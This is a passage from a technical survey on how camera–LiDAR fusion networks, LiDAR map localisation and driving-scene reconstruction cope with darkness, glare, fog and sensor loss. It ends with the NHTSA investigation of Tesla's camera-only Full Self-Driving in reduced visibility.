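Without such training, a network that loses its cameras can perform far worse than one that uses only LiDAR. Bai and colleagues set the features from all six cameras to zero in networks that had always had images during training. The network that joined image features to points fell from 63.3% to 39.5% mAP, about 20 points below the LiDAR-only network's 60.0%. TransFusion fell only from 65.6% to 61.7%, because its first set of boxes comes from LiDAR.

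Random removal doesn't fully solve the problem. Mohan and colleagues retrained the three earlier methods with the same kind of camera removal as UP-Fuse, then tested them and UP-Fuse without a camera on the standard nuScenes validation scenes. The table shows PQ in percent.

| Method | Separate LiDAR-only version | Camera working | Camera removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
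| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

After losing the camera, the earlier methods still scored 4 to 5 points lower than LiDAR-only networks. Training on damaged images can also make a network rely too little on the camera. In a version of UP-Fuse without the reliability estimate, this training lowered the score on undamaged data from 79.6% to 78.9%. Adding the estimate raised the score to 80.7%.

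A missing image is easy to recognise because it is an array of zeros, but a night image contains noise, bright lamps and faint outlines that produce misleading features. *MultiCorrupt*, from 2024, gives some evidence of this. It tested five fusion detectors and calculated how much of its nuScenes detection score each one kept, averaged over three strengths of damage. CMT, a detector trained with sensors randomly missing, kept 97.4% when the benchmark dropped camera frames, 94.8% in simulated darkness and 93.7% in simulated overexposure. The comparison is not exact, because the benchmark dropped only some of the frames but damaged all of the images in the other two tests.

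CMT was nevertheless the most robust of the five across all ten kinds of damage. *MultiCorrupt* attributes this partly to the random removal and partly to keeping the data from each sensor separate until the queries use them. SparseFusion, which runs separate camera and LiDAR branches and combines their results late, came second. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two sensors early and gives them equal importance, came last.

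TransFusion kept the largest share of its score in simulated darkness, 98.8%, falling from 70.8 on undamaged data to about 70.0. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports that a LiDAR-only version scores 70.1 on undamaged data, so the darkness removed roughly what the camera had added. A network can keep nearly all of its score in the dark because it never gained much from the camera.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption*, show this more directly by corrupting one sensor's data at a time. They built several fusion networks on the same LiDAR detector and measured average precision for cars on KITTI-C. A network that merges features on a top-down grid fell from 82.5% to 82.1% when they added strong simulated sun only to the camera image, and to 69.5% when they disturbed only the LiDAR points. A network that merges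 the data in small 3D boxes was more sensitive to the camera, falling from 85.5% to 79.3% with a damaged image but only to 84.6% with damaged points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the grid network depends heavily on LiDAR and makes poor use of the camera.

### Newer designs

Recent methods mostly try to make the weighting depend on the current data. Huang and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a small network chooses a LiDAR weight between 0 and 1 and gives the camera the rest. In strong simulated sun, this raised the average precision of four existing detectors by 0.5 to 7.2 points, and the average LiDAR weight rose in all four. However, one of the detectors, VFF, lost almost 3 points on undamaged data.

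A camera and a LiDAR both provide evidence of an object's class, position and size, but only the camera records colour and only the LiDAR measures distance precisely. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to separate the features both sensors share from those specific to each. The training rewards similarity between the shared features from the two sensors and penalises overlap between shared and specific features.

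Setting all the shared features to zero would trivially satisfy these two rules, because zeros match perfectly and overlap with nothing. The team therefore also requires the shared features to detect objects by themselves during training. This requirement raised mAP on undamaged data from 67.6% to 68.6%, compared with 68.5% for the BEVFusion network they started from.

The network then produces three sets of features, one based mainly on the camera, one mainly on the LiDAR and one on both. A small module weights each set, and the network adds the weighted sets together. If the image is bad, shared features from the LiDAR can replace the damaged ones from the camera.

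Ding and colleagues trained on undamaged data and tested with simulated damage. The table shows mAP, in percent, under the most severe damage to the camera images.

| Network | Undamaged | Added brightness | Low light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| MetaBEV | 68.6 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | 69.5 | 68.8 | 62.3 |

The new design almost eliminated the loss from added brightness, but in low light it was only 0.3 points better than BEVFusion. All four networks also scored lower in low light than the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, which Zhao and colleagues list at 65.1%. The test software changes only the images, so darkness can't affect a LiDAR-only network, and turning the cameras off and using that network would have given a better result in low light than any of the four.

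**Choosing a branch for each object.** *SARFusion* has a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a combined branch, and sends each object query to one of them. It can use the LiDAR branch for a nearby car and the camera branch for a distant pedestrian with few LiDAR points. The choice depends on the features around the object and on an estimate of the overall conditions, which the network learns to make from short text descriptions of the training scenes. During training, the team corrupts or removes one sensor's data and teaches the network to choose the branch that uses the other sensor.

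SARFusion's mAP fell from 71.1% on undamaged data to 68.3% in simulated strong sunlight. In the same sunlight test, BEVFusion scored 64.4% and TransFusion 55.1%. This test also disturbs the LiDAR points, so it doesn't isolate the effect of glare on the camera.

Zhao and colleagues report that SARFusion leads the next-best network by 2.0 points in sunlight and 7.8 in fog, but these margins appear to be wrong. They list CMT at 61.4% in fog and 66.3% in sunlight, whereas the earlier RoboFusion tests by Song and colleagues give 66.3% in fog and 63.6% in sunlight. CMT's numbers seem to have been shifted by one column. With the earlier values, SARFusion leads the next-best network in the table by 3.4 points in sunlight and 2.9 in fog. RoboDistill, which the table leaves out, scored slightly higher in sunlight, at 68.6%, after training on similar simulated damage.

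It is also unclear how much the choice of branch contributes. On undamaged data, a single combined branch scored 70.7% mAP and the full system 71.1%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the single branch performs in simulated sunlight, so the robustness could come from other parts of the network or from its training. Training all the parts together from the start, instead of in stages, reduced mAP on undamaged data to 65.7%.

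*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to an existing network, after the step that merges the sensor data. The module reduces the influence of damaged regions and is meant to restore weakened features. It improved mAP by 4.4 points in low light but by only 1.2 when camera images were missing. It could suit cars already on the road because it leaves the original fusion design unchanged.

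Reliability weights also help in real-world bad weather. In Park and colleagues' tests of RAF, ordinary fusion with a camera improved detection when the image was clear but reduced it when something covered the whole image. RAF's weighting avoided most of that loss.

### When both sensors fail together

Weighting can only make the network rely more on a sensor that still works. Darkness usually doesn't affect the LiDAR, but fog and snow degrade the data from both sensors. Ding and colleagues tested this in simulated heavy weather. The table shows mAP, in percent.

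| Network and weather | LiDAR damaged | Camera damaged | Both damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion, fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Ding and colleagues, fog | 65.6 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| BEVFusion, snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Ding and colleagues, snow | 66.5 | 64.1 | 58.4 |

Snow on the LiDAR data alone lowered BEVFusion's score by 3.7 points, and snow on the images alone lowered it by 5.5. Snow on both lowered it by 12.1, more than the sum of the two. When only one sensor is damaged, the other makes up for some of its errors, but it can't do this when both are damaged. The new design reduced the combined loss considerably in fog but only slightly in snow.

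Shared failures also undermine a common safety calculation, which multiplies the sensors' miss rates as if their misses were independent. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians, this gives a one in 10,000 chance that both miss the same pedestrian. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which makes up 2% of driving, and each sensor misses half the pedestrians there. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss a quarter of the pedestrians in fog, or one in 200 overall, which is 50 times the calculated rate.

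Some fusion designs can't make full use of the camera when LiDAR fails. UP-Fuse uses LiDAR distances to place camera features, so missing or false LiDAR points can put good image features in the wrong place. Mohan and colleagues call this the main obstacle to making their method robust to LiDAR failures. TransFusion also relies mainly on LiDAR for its first set of boxes. When *MultiCorrupt* cut the LiDAR from 32 beams to between 16 and 4, TransFusion kept only 63% of its score on average, the lowest share of the five detectors, even though its cameras were unaffected.

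## LiDAR in 3D maps and road reconstruction

Many automated cars compare their sensor data with a stored 3D map of the road. The map contains the positions of lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, including ones that a camera can't make out in the dark. It only helps if the car knows its position on the map to within a few tens of centimetres, and satellite positioning often can't provide this between tall buildings or in tunnels. A car can also work out its position from LiDAR points or camera images, and bad light affects the two methods very differently.

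### How a car aligns LiDAR scans with a map

To build a map, software has to work out how the sensor moved between scans. A common method, iterative closest point, pairs each point in the new scan with the nearest point in the previous one. It finds the shift and rotation that bring the pairs closest together, then repeats both steps until the result stops changing. If the car has moved 1 metre forward, the poles and walls ahead are 1 metre closer, so the software can calculate the car's movement and add the new scan to the map in the right place.

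Each alignment has a small error, and these errors add up. If the software underestimates every metre by 1 millimetre, it is a metre off after a kilometre. In *GroundLoc* (2025), this drift pushed the error of KISS-ICP, a program that works without a stored map, above the team's limit in every recording. With loop closure, software can recognise when a mapping car has returned to a place it already scanned and spread the accumulated error over the whole loop.

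Once a map exists, a car can match each new scan to it directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, used a method that divides the map into cells and stores the average position of the points in each cell and how far they spread in each direction. The software then looks for the vehicle position that minimises this error:

E = sum of (p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ)

Here p is a scan point placed using the trial position, μ is the average position of the map points in its cell, and Σ is their covariance, which describes their spread. Suppose a cell contains part of a flat wall, and its points spread 3 centimetres perpendicular to the wall and 30 centimetres along it. A scan point 15 centimetres in front of the wall adds (15 / 3)², or 25, to the error, while one 15 centimetres off along the wall adds only (15 / 30)², or 0.25. The wall therefore fixes the car's distance from it, but the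 car's position along the road is fixed by poles, corners and side streets.

This calculation does not depend on visible light. Wang and colleagues used it to steer a car automatically along the same routes by day and by night on a 69-acre test track in China. They then used the LiDAR positions to pair day and night camera images taken within 5 centimetres of each other, because the images themselves look too different to match easily. Four people checked the 13,811 pairs and removed almost a third because the moving objects differed or the error was 10 centimetres or more. The remaining 9,538 pairs are good evidence that LiDAR positions are usually repeatable in the dark, though not always to the centimetre.

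### Why camera maps depend on the light

A typical camera map consists of distinctive points, such as the corners of windows. Software describes the brightness pattern around each point with a list of numbers, finds the same point in several photographs, and calculates its 3D position from where the lines of sight cross. A car finds its position by looking for these points in a new image. Some matches are wrong, so the software calculates a position from each of many small sets of matches and keeps the position that fits the most matches overall.

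Brightness patterns in camera images change with the light. The corner of a shadow may look like a good landmark at noon but be metres away by mid-afternoon, and a window that is dark by day can be bright at night. In *LiDAR Odometry Methodologies for Autonomous Driving*, Jonnavithula, Lyu and Zhang (2021) name changing light as a cause of the errors that build up when a car estimates its motion from images.

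*Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017) found that every method tested failed to localize a large share of the night images recorded from a car. *VIZARD* (2019) reported a median error of about 20 centimetres, but its system failed at night on a stretch with no street lamps or nearby buildings.

Newer methods are much better but still lose accuracy at night. *ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores photographs with an estimated distance for each pixel, and matches whole images instead of selected points. The table shows the percentage of test images from five sites in Oxford that each method placed within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees.

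| Method | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected points (SuperPoint and LightGlue) | 95.4 | 49.6 |
| Whole-image matching with a conventional 3D map | 93.8 | 70.6 |
| *ImLoc* | 97.9 | 74.8 |

Night results for *ImLoc* ranged from 37% at one site to 87% at another, so the site matters as much as the method. Allowing errors of up to 1 metre and 10 degrees raised the average only to 83%, which means most of the failures exceeded those limits. The images do not come from driving, where a car's headlamps would light some of the scene.

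Headlights seem to help. In *Keeping an Eye on Things* (2021), a camera-guided robot repeated a path 40 times between 3 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., using headlights in the dark. Its typical error was 4.9 centimetres, and 7.0 in the worst run. It found the fewest matches in the dark, and sun flare also reduced matches at sunrise and sunset, but only three frames had too few to use. The robot had an easier task than most cars because it followed one known path and saw everything from nearly the same viewpoint each time. Still, the result shows that cameras can localise accurately at night.

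Systems can also match camera images to LiDAR data. *VXP* (2024) reports that software struggled to recognise places by comparing night images with daytime ones, and that comparing images with LiDAR scans was more accurate. In *(LC)²* (2023), image-based loop closures corrected the map when both drives took place by day but failed when one took place at night. Matching LiDAR scans to images gave similar errors in both cases. *Night-Voyager* (2025) instead uses streetlights as landmarks because they are easy to detect in the dark.

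### Forty mapping programs in the dark

*Towards Robust Sensor-Fusion Ground SLAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 programs on recordings from one wheeled robot with cameras and LiDARs. The programs had to estimate the robot's path without a stored map. The table shows typical position errors in metres for five of them.

| Program and main sensors | Indoors, person moving (72 m) | Indoors, lights switched on and off (74 m) | Outdoors at night (113 m) | Long corridor (332 m) |
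| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VINS-Mono (camera) | 0.43 | 2.70 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| VIW-Fusion (camera and wheel sensors) | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 5.58 |
| Fast-LIO2 (LiDAR) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | failed |
| CT-LIO (LiDAR) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 3.56 |
| Ground-Fusion++ (camera, LiDAR and others) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

All five programs also used motion sensors. At night, VINS-Mono did worse than counting wheel rotations, which gave an error of 5.5 metres. Four of the ten camera-based programs lost track completely, and the most accurate of the ten, VIW-Fusion, was off by 0.77 metres. Eleven of the 20 LiDAR programs stayed within 0.3 metres.

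Some LiDAR programs also failed at night, including LIO-SAM, which Wang and colleagues used to make their map. But LIO-SAM was already off by 5.1 metres indoors with a person moving nearby, so darkness is an unlikely cause. How well a program suits the LiDAR it is used with probably matters more.

There was no daytime run on the same outdoor route, so the comparison shows the effect of darkness less clearly than the indoor runs show the effect of changing light. The robot also moved at about half a metre per second and had a low-resolution camera. The large gap between the two sensors is convincing, but the errors in metres don't apply to a car.

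### Tunnels, repeated structures and outdated maps

In a smooth tunnel, every surface is like the wall in the earlier example. Moving the scan 5 metres along the tunnel barely changes the fit, so the software can't determine how far the car has travelled. This is why Fast-LIO2 failed in the corridor even though the lights were on. *LIMOncello* (2025) tested LiDAR programs in a tunnel, and only one kept a stable path to the end.

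Ground-Fusion++ relies on LiDAR until a scan has too few distinctive features or aligns badly, then switches to its cameras and wheel sensors. Cameras can use flat stains, signs and markings, but they work poorly at tunnel exits, where the model car in Gamache and colleagues' experiment lost almost all its image matches.

LiDAR can also produce mapping errors where places have similar shapes. *VVLoc* (2026) reports that LiDAR-based loop closure wrongly matched different levels of a structure because their layouts were similar, which joined separate roads on the map. Camera-based loop closure produced a better map.

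A map also becomes outdated when the road changes. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) describes how a LiDAR map made on a clear day no longer matched the road after snowbanks formed. The software aligned the new scans with the old road surface at the wrong height and tilt. Accuracy was good when the map and the scans both came from clear days or both from days with snowbanks, so the mismatch caused the errors. Parked cars that were recorded in the map but have since left cause a milder version of this problem.

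If a vehicle leaves the mapped area, its software can still estimate its position by aligning successive LiDAR scans, but the error grows. One of the methods that *LP-LIL* (2026) compares resumes map matching only after a new match passes a check, because a wrong match would be worse than none.

### How shadows become part of a reconstructed road

Developers also turn recorded drives into realistic 3D models. They can add a pedestrian to the model or move the car to another lane, then test how the driving software reacts. Reconstructing these models from photographs works like camera mapping but covers every visible surface and adds colour. It assumes that a surface looks the same in every photograph.

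Moving shadows break this assumption. When the sun is 45 degrees high, an 8-metre lamp post casts an 8-metre shadow, and its tip moves by roughly 2 metres an hour. If software combines images from a morning drive and a midday drive, it may match shadow edges that have moved and put false points above or below the road. It may also average the images into a grey smear. A passing car's shadow causes the same problem within seconds.

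Exposure changes have a similar effect. A camera facing the shaded side of a street uses a longer exposure than one facing the sunny side, so the same wall can look brighter in one image than in the other. *MCSplat* (2026) describes the visible seams this leaves between the cameras' views in a reconstructed scene.

A shadow that stays still during a short drive causes no mismatch, but the reconstruction can include it in the surface colour. In a photograph, asphalt that reflects 10% of the light in open shade at 10,000 lux looks as bright as a surface that reflects 1% in full sun at 100,000 lux. The software can therefore model a dark patch as either shadow or dark paint. If it models the patch as paint, the patch remains when a developer moves the simulated sun. LiDAR intensity can distinguish the two, because shaded and sunlit asphalt return the same amount of laser light.

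### Neural reconstruction with LiDAR

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives a colour and a density for any position and viewing direction. To draw a pixel, software samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours, giving little weight to points behind dense material. Training adjusts the network until the drawn images match the photographs.

Gaussian splatting is much faster because it replaces the network with many soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has an opacity α between 0 and 1, and its weight in a pixel is α multiplied by the share of light that gets through the ellipsoids in front. If the first ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the one behind it 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

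Both methods can reproduce the photographs even when they get the shape of the scene wrong. On plain asphalt, ellipsoids at the wrong distance may still match every photograph, and the error appears only when the simulated car changes lanes. Many driving methods therefore place the initial ellipsoids at points measured by LiDAR.

*InvRGB+L* (Chen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2025) also uses LiDAR intensity to separate shadows from surface colour. Each ellipsoid stores how much visible light and how much laser light its surface reflects, while the sun and sky have their own settings. The training penalises differences in visible colour within a region that reflects the laser evenly, so the software has to model a shadow on asphalt as a change in light. This could go wrong where differently coloured paints reflect infrared equally.

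Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) model night lighting in *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting*. One part of their method estimates the general light in the scene at each moment, and another handles sharp highlights from headlamps and reflectors.

Both teams measure image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 × log10 (255 / e)

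Here e is the typical error in pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows PSNR in decibels, where higher is better.

| Test | Compared with | Score of the comparison | Score of the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the light from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. (Chen and colleagues) | UrbanIR, camera only | 28.84 | 30.42 |
| The same | Own method without the LiDAR rule for colour | 29.97 | 30.42 |
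| Reconstructing a daytime drive (Chen and colleagues) | Own method without LiDAR | 33.35 | 34.76 |
| Reconstructing night drives, nuScenes (Kim and colleagues) | OmniRe | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| Reconstructing night drives, Waymo (Kim and colleagues) | OmniRe | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| New views at night, nuScenes (Kim and colleagues) | OmniRe | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| New views at night, Waymo (Kim and colleagues) | OmniRe | 28.5 | 28.8 |

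These gains are modest. LiDAR reduced the typical brightness error in the daytime reconstruction from 5.5 to 4.7 levels out of 255. In the relighting test, which used a single scene, the LiDAR rule for colour accounts for less than a third of the improvement over UrbanIR. But PSNR may understate the benefit, because it averages over the whole picture and a false shadow beside a car may cover only a small part of it.

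Earlier methods of this kind also start from LiDAR points, so the gains Kim and colleagues report come from the lighting model. The new views were frames left out of the same drives, so the test doesn't measure how well the method renders the scene from another lane.

Moving objects need separate treatment. When Chen and colleagues treated a scene with moving cars as static, PSNR fell from 34.76 to 29.13. A LiDAR scan puts few points on a distant pedestrian, and *MCSplat* shows examples where distances estimated from images were better than LiDAR distances around pedestrians. A realistic model also needs camera images for its colours.

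Chen and colleagues also used their model to turn daytime drives into artificial night images. After a car detector trained on 100 of these, its mAP on 50 real night images rose from 23.6% to 32.1%. The comparison detector had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from training on more images from the same dataset. Their lighting model includes only the sun and sky, so it is unsuitable for reconstructing real night drives.

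### LiDAR as the reference for camera distances

People can't label the distance of each pixel by eye, so developers often use LiDAR to train neural networks that estimate distance from camera images. They record images and LiDAR points together, project the points into the images, and train the network to predict the points' distances. Cars without LiDAR can then use the trained network.

In *Selection, Not Fusion*, Hou and Ohtsuki (2026) trained a network called SemoDepth in this way on nuScenes. It estimates a distance for every pixel from a camera image and 40 to 100 radar points. One LiDAR scan covers only a small share of the pixels, so the training data also combined 160 scans. They scored the network against single scans, which are sparser but cleaner. The table shows the average distance error within 80 metres for SemoDepth and for FusionMamba, which mixes the camera and radar data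 earlier.

| Conditions | Frames | SemoDepth | FusionMamba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 5,282 | 1.18 m | 1.53 m |
| Night | 587 | 2.25 m | 2.14 m |
| Rain (day or night) | 1,061 | 1.68 m | 1.98 m |

SemoDepth's error almost doubled at night. A measure that gives more weight to nearby errors rose by a similar factor, so the increase is not limited to distant objects. The camera is the likely cause, because removing the radar data raised the error over all frames by only 3.3%. The exact night figure is uncertain, and a second training run gave 2.15 metres. Night and day frames also show different scenes, so darkness may not explain the whole increase.

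This comparison is possible because LiDAR distances are about as accurate at night as by day. If a second camera had provided the reference, its errors would also have grown in the dark, making the scores hard to interpret.

The reference also contains errors. At 20 scans a second, 160 combined scans cover 8 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second leaves a 12-metre trail of points. Hou and Ohtsuki filtered the combined scans and changed the training to reduce the effect of such errors. This lowered a measure of large distance errors by 7% to 10%, but some traces remained in the network's predictions. Single scans avoid the trails but contain no points where the laser gets no echo, for example on a wet road or a slanted black car, so a camera network's measurements of these surfaces don't count towards its score.

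## Detecting that a sensor has been blinded

A fusion network can rely less on a blinded camera only if the software detects the blinding. A car with only cameras has no other type of sensor to rely on, so its software has to change how the car drives or get the driver to take over. Degradation detection is software that detects when a sensor has become unreliable, assesses whether the car can still drive safely, and then slows the car, stops it or warns the driver in time. The assessment depends on speed as well as on the image. Glare that hides everything beyond 60 metres hardly matters in a car park, but it is dangerous on a motorway.

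### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its software warns the driver two seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. The obstacle is then 60 metres away. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs this distance to stop:

v² / (2a) = 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres

The car can't stop in time even if it starts braking the moment the warning appears. A driver takes longer, as the table shows.

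| Response to the warning | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car brakes by itself at once | 60 m | 28 km/h |
| Driver brakes after 1 second | 30 m | 79 km/h |
| Driver brakes after 1.5 seconds | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| Driver brakes after 2 seconds | 0 m | 108 km/h |

To stop in time, a driver who reacts in one second needs the warning 94 metres (3.1 seconds) before the obstacle, and one who reacts in two seconds needs it 124 metres (4.1 seconds) before. Steering around the obstacle takes less room, but a driver who has just looked up into a low sun may not know where the obstacle is.

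Two seconds' warning can be enough if the obstacle is moving. If a lorry ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second, the car closes the gap at only 10 metres per second, so the lorry is 20 metres ahead when the warning comes. After a one-second delay, 10 metres remain, and the driver needs about 7 metres of that gap to slow to the lorry's speed.

Slowing down early makes the timing less critical. With a one-second reaction time, a car can stop within 60 metres from 82 km/h and within 40 metres from 64 km/h. Software that estimates how far the camera can see could therefore lower the speed as that distance shrinks. A driverless car has to do something like this because there is nobody to warn. But slowing sharply or stopping in a fog bank exposes the car to traffic from behind, so the software can't brake whenever its estimate is uncertain.

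### Signals that a camera is failing

The simplest signal that a camera has been blinded is the share of its image that is saturated, but this is crude because a small patch of glare can hide the most important object. A car 100 metres ahead covers about 36 by 30 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, or 0.05% of a two-megapixel image. A system that waits until 5% of the image saturates would miss a glare patch just large enough to hide that car. Giving more weight to pixels along the planned path helps.

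Low contrast is a better signal for fog and for the haze that glare adds to an image. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 47% of its contrast against the sky, and one 100 metres away keeps about 22%. Software can look for this drop in contrast with distance, for example by checking how far ahead it can still find lane markings. But a snow-covered road has little contrast even in clear air, and some roads have no markings.

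Dirt on the lens or windscreen is easier to recognise, because it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves past.

A sudden drop in a detection network's confidence can also be a warning. If its confidence in the car ahead falls from 0.95 to 0.4 within a second while the distance hardly changes, the image has probably got worse. But networks can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images, and even Mohan and colleagues' reliability estimate worked less well for a badly exposed image than for a missing one.

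The remaining way to detect a blinded sensor is to compare it with another sensor. If a radar tracks an object 80 metres ahead and the camera doesn't detect it, one of them is wrong. It may not be the camera, because the radar echo could be a ghost or come from an overhead sign. But the disagreement is still a reason to slow the car before it's clear which sensor is wrong.

All of these signals need a threshold, and because severe degradation is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose glare blinds a camera for one second in every thousand, and a detector that checks once a second catches 90% of the blinded seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 seconds of driving (about 28 hours), it would give 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon ignore it. Requiring the signal to persist for several seconds removes many false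 alarms, but at motorway speed the car travels 30 metres during each second of delay.

### Why a camera-only system can't check for what it missed

When a camera network detects no car ahead, the road may be empty or glare may be hiding a car, and the list of detected objects is the same in both cases. Software can detect that the image is poor, but without another kind of sensor it has no independent measurement to reveal a particular object the camera missed.

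Earlier frames provide a partial substitute. A car that was 50 metres ahead a moment ago can't have vanished, so the software can keep it in memory, predict its motion and treat its disappearance as a sign that something is wrong. This doesn't work for an object the network never detected, such as a stopped car that was inside the glare from the start. A second camera helps if it has a different viewpoint or cleaner glass in front of it, but the sun can blind two cameras behind the same windscreen at once.

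A supervising driver is also an independent check, though the same glare or fog may affect the driver's eyes. Radar and LiDAR can't always provide a check on the camera, because dense fog can blind a LiDAR as well, and a conventional radar may discard the echo from a stopped car.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras while the driver supervises. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD that covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

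On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. According to NHTSA's opening summary for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

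In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed to the degradation detection system's failure to recognise the problem and warn the driver.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD did not recognise the degradation or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't separate these two failures, but software could treat only the first, the sudden loss of a tracked vehicle, as a warning sign.

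The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and the updated system.

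In July, NHTSA asked for much more detail in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. The agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. These intervals determine how much time a driver has to take over. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road may notice a silent message later than a chime, though no test results on this change are public.

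NHTSA also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two versions of the software, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

The case mostly excludes darkness. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and NHTSA notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. The nine crashes are therefore evidence about glare, fog and dust, but provide little evidence about how well FSD drives at night.

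### Tesla's removal of radar and its photon-counting claim

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA writes that the company developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Elon Musk justified removing radar by writing that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras alone were likely to be safer. He also wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed. Electrek presents this as a private admission that radar makes cameras safer, which leaves out his condition that the radar be high-resolution. That condition is a weaker defence of using cameras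 alone now that imaging radars with much better resolution are on sale.

Musk's argument is about combining measurements and applies less well to detecting degradation. A system can use radar only to check whether the camera has missed something, without changing the camera's estimate of where anything is. This would cause more false alarms from ghost returns and roadside metal.

It is unclear whether radar would have prevented these crashes. Even a conventional radar tracks a moving car through glare, fog and dust, but it may filter out a stopped one, and NHTSA didn't specify in its summaries whether the vehicles ahead were moving. The pedestrian in the fatal crash would have returned a much weaker echo than a car.

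In April 2025 Tesla told investors it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name appears to refer to giving the network raw sensor values instead of a processed picture.

A camera's raw values could plausibly help in moderate glare, but they can't eliminate its effects because saturated pixels and the noise from scattered light remain. In fog or dust, much of the light from a distant object never reaches the lens.

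NHTSA asked Tesla for its test results on photon counting, a list of the cars that have it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. These answers would be much better evidence than the earnings call.

The letter's most widely reported request is for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The document isn't public. Electrek argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The title could equally refer to a few incidents from before 2021, or to an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected.

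Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any decision by NHTSA appears to be public. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean a result by about September 2027.

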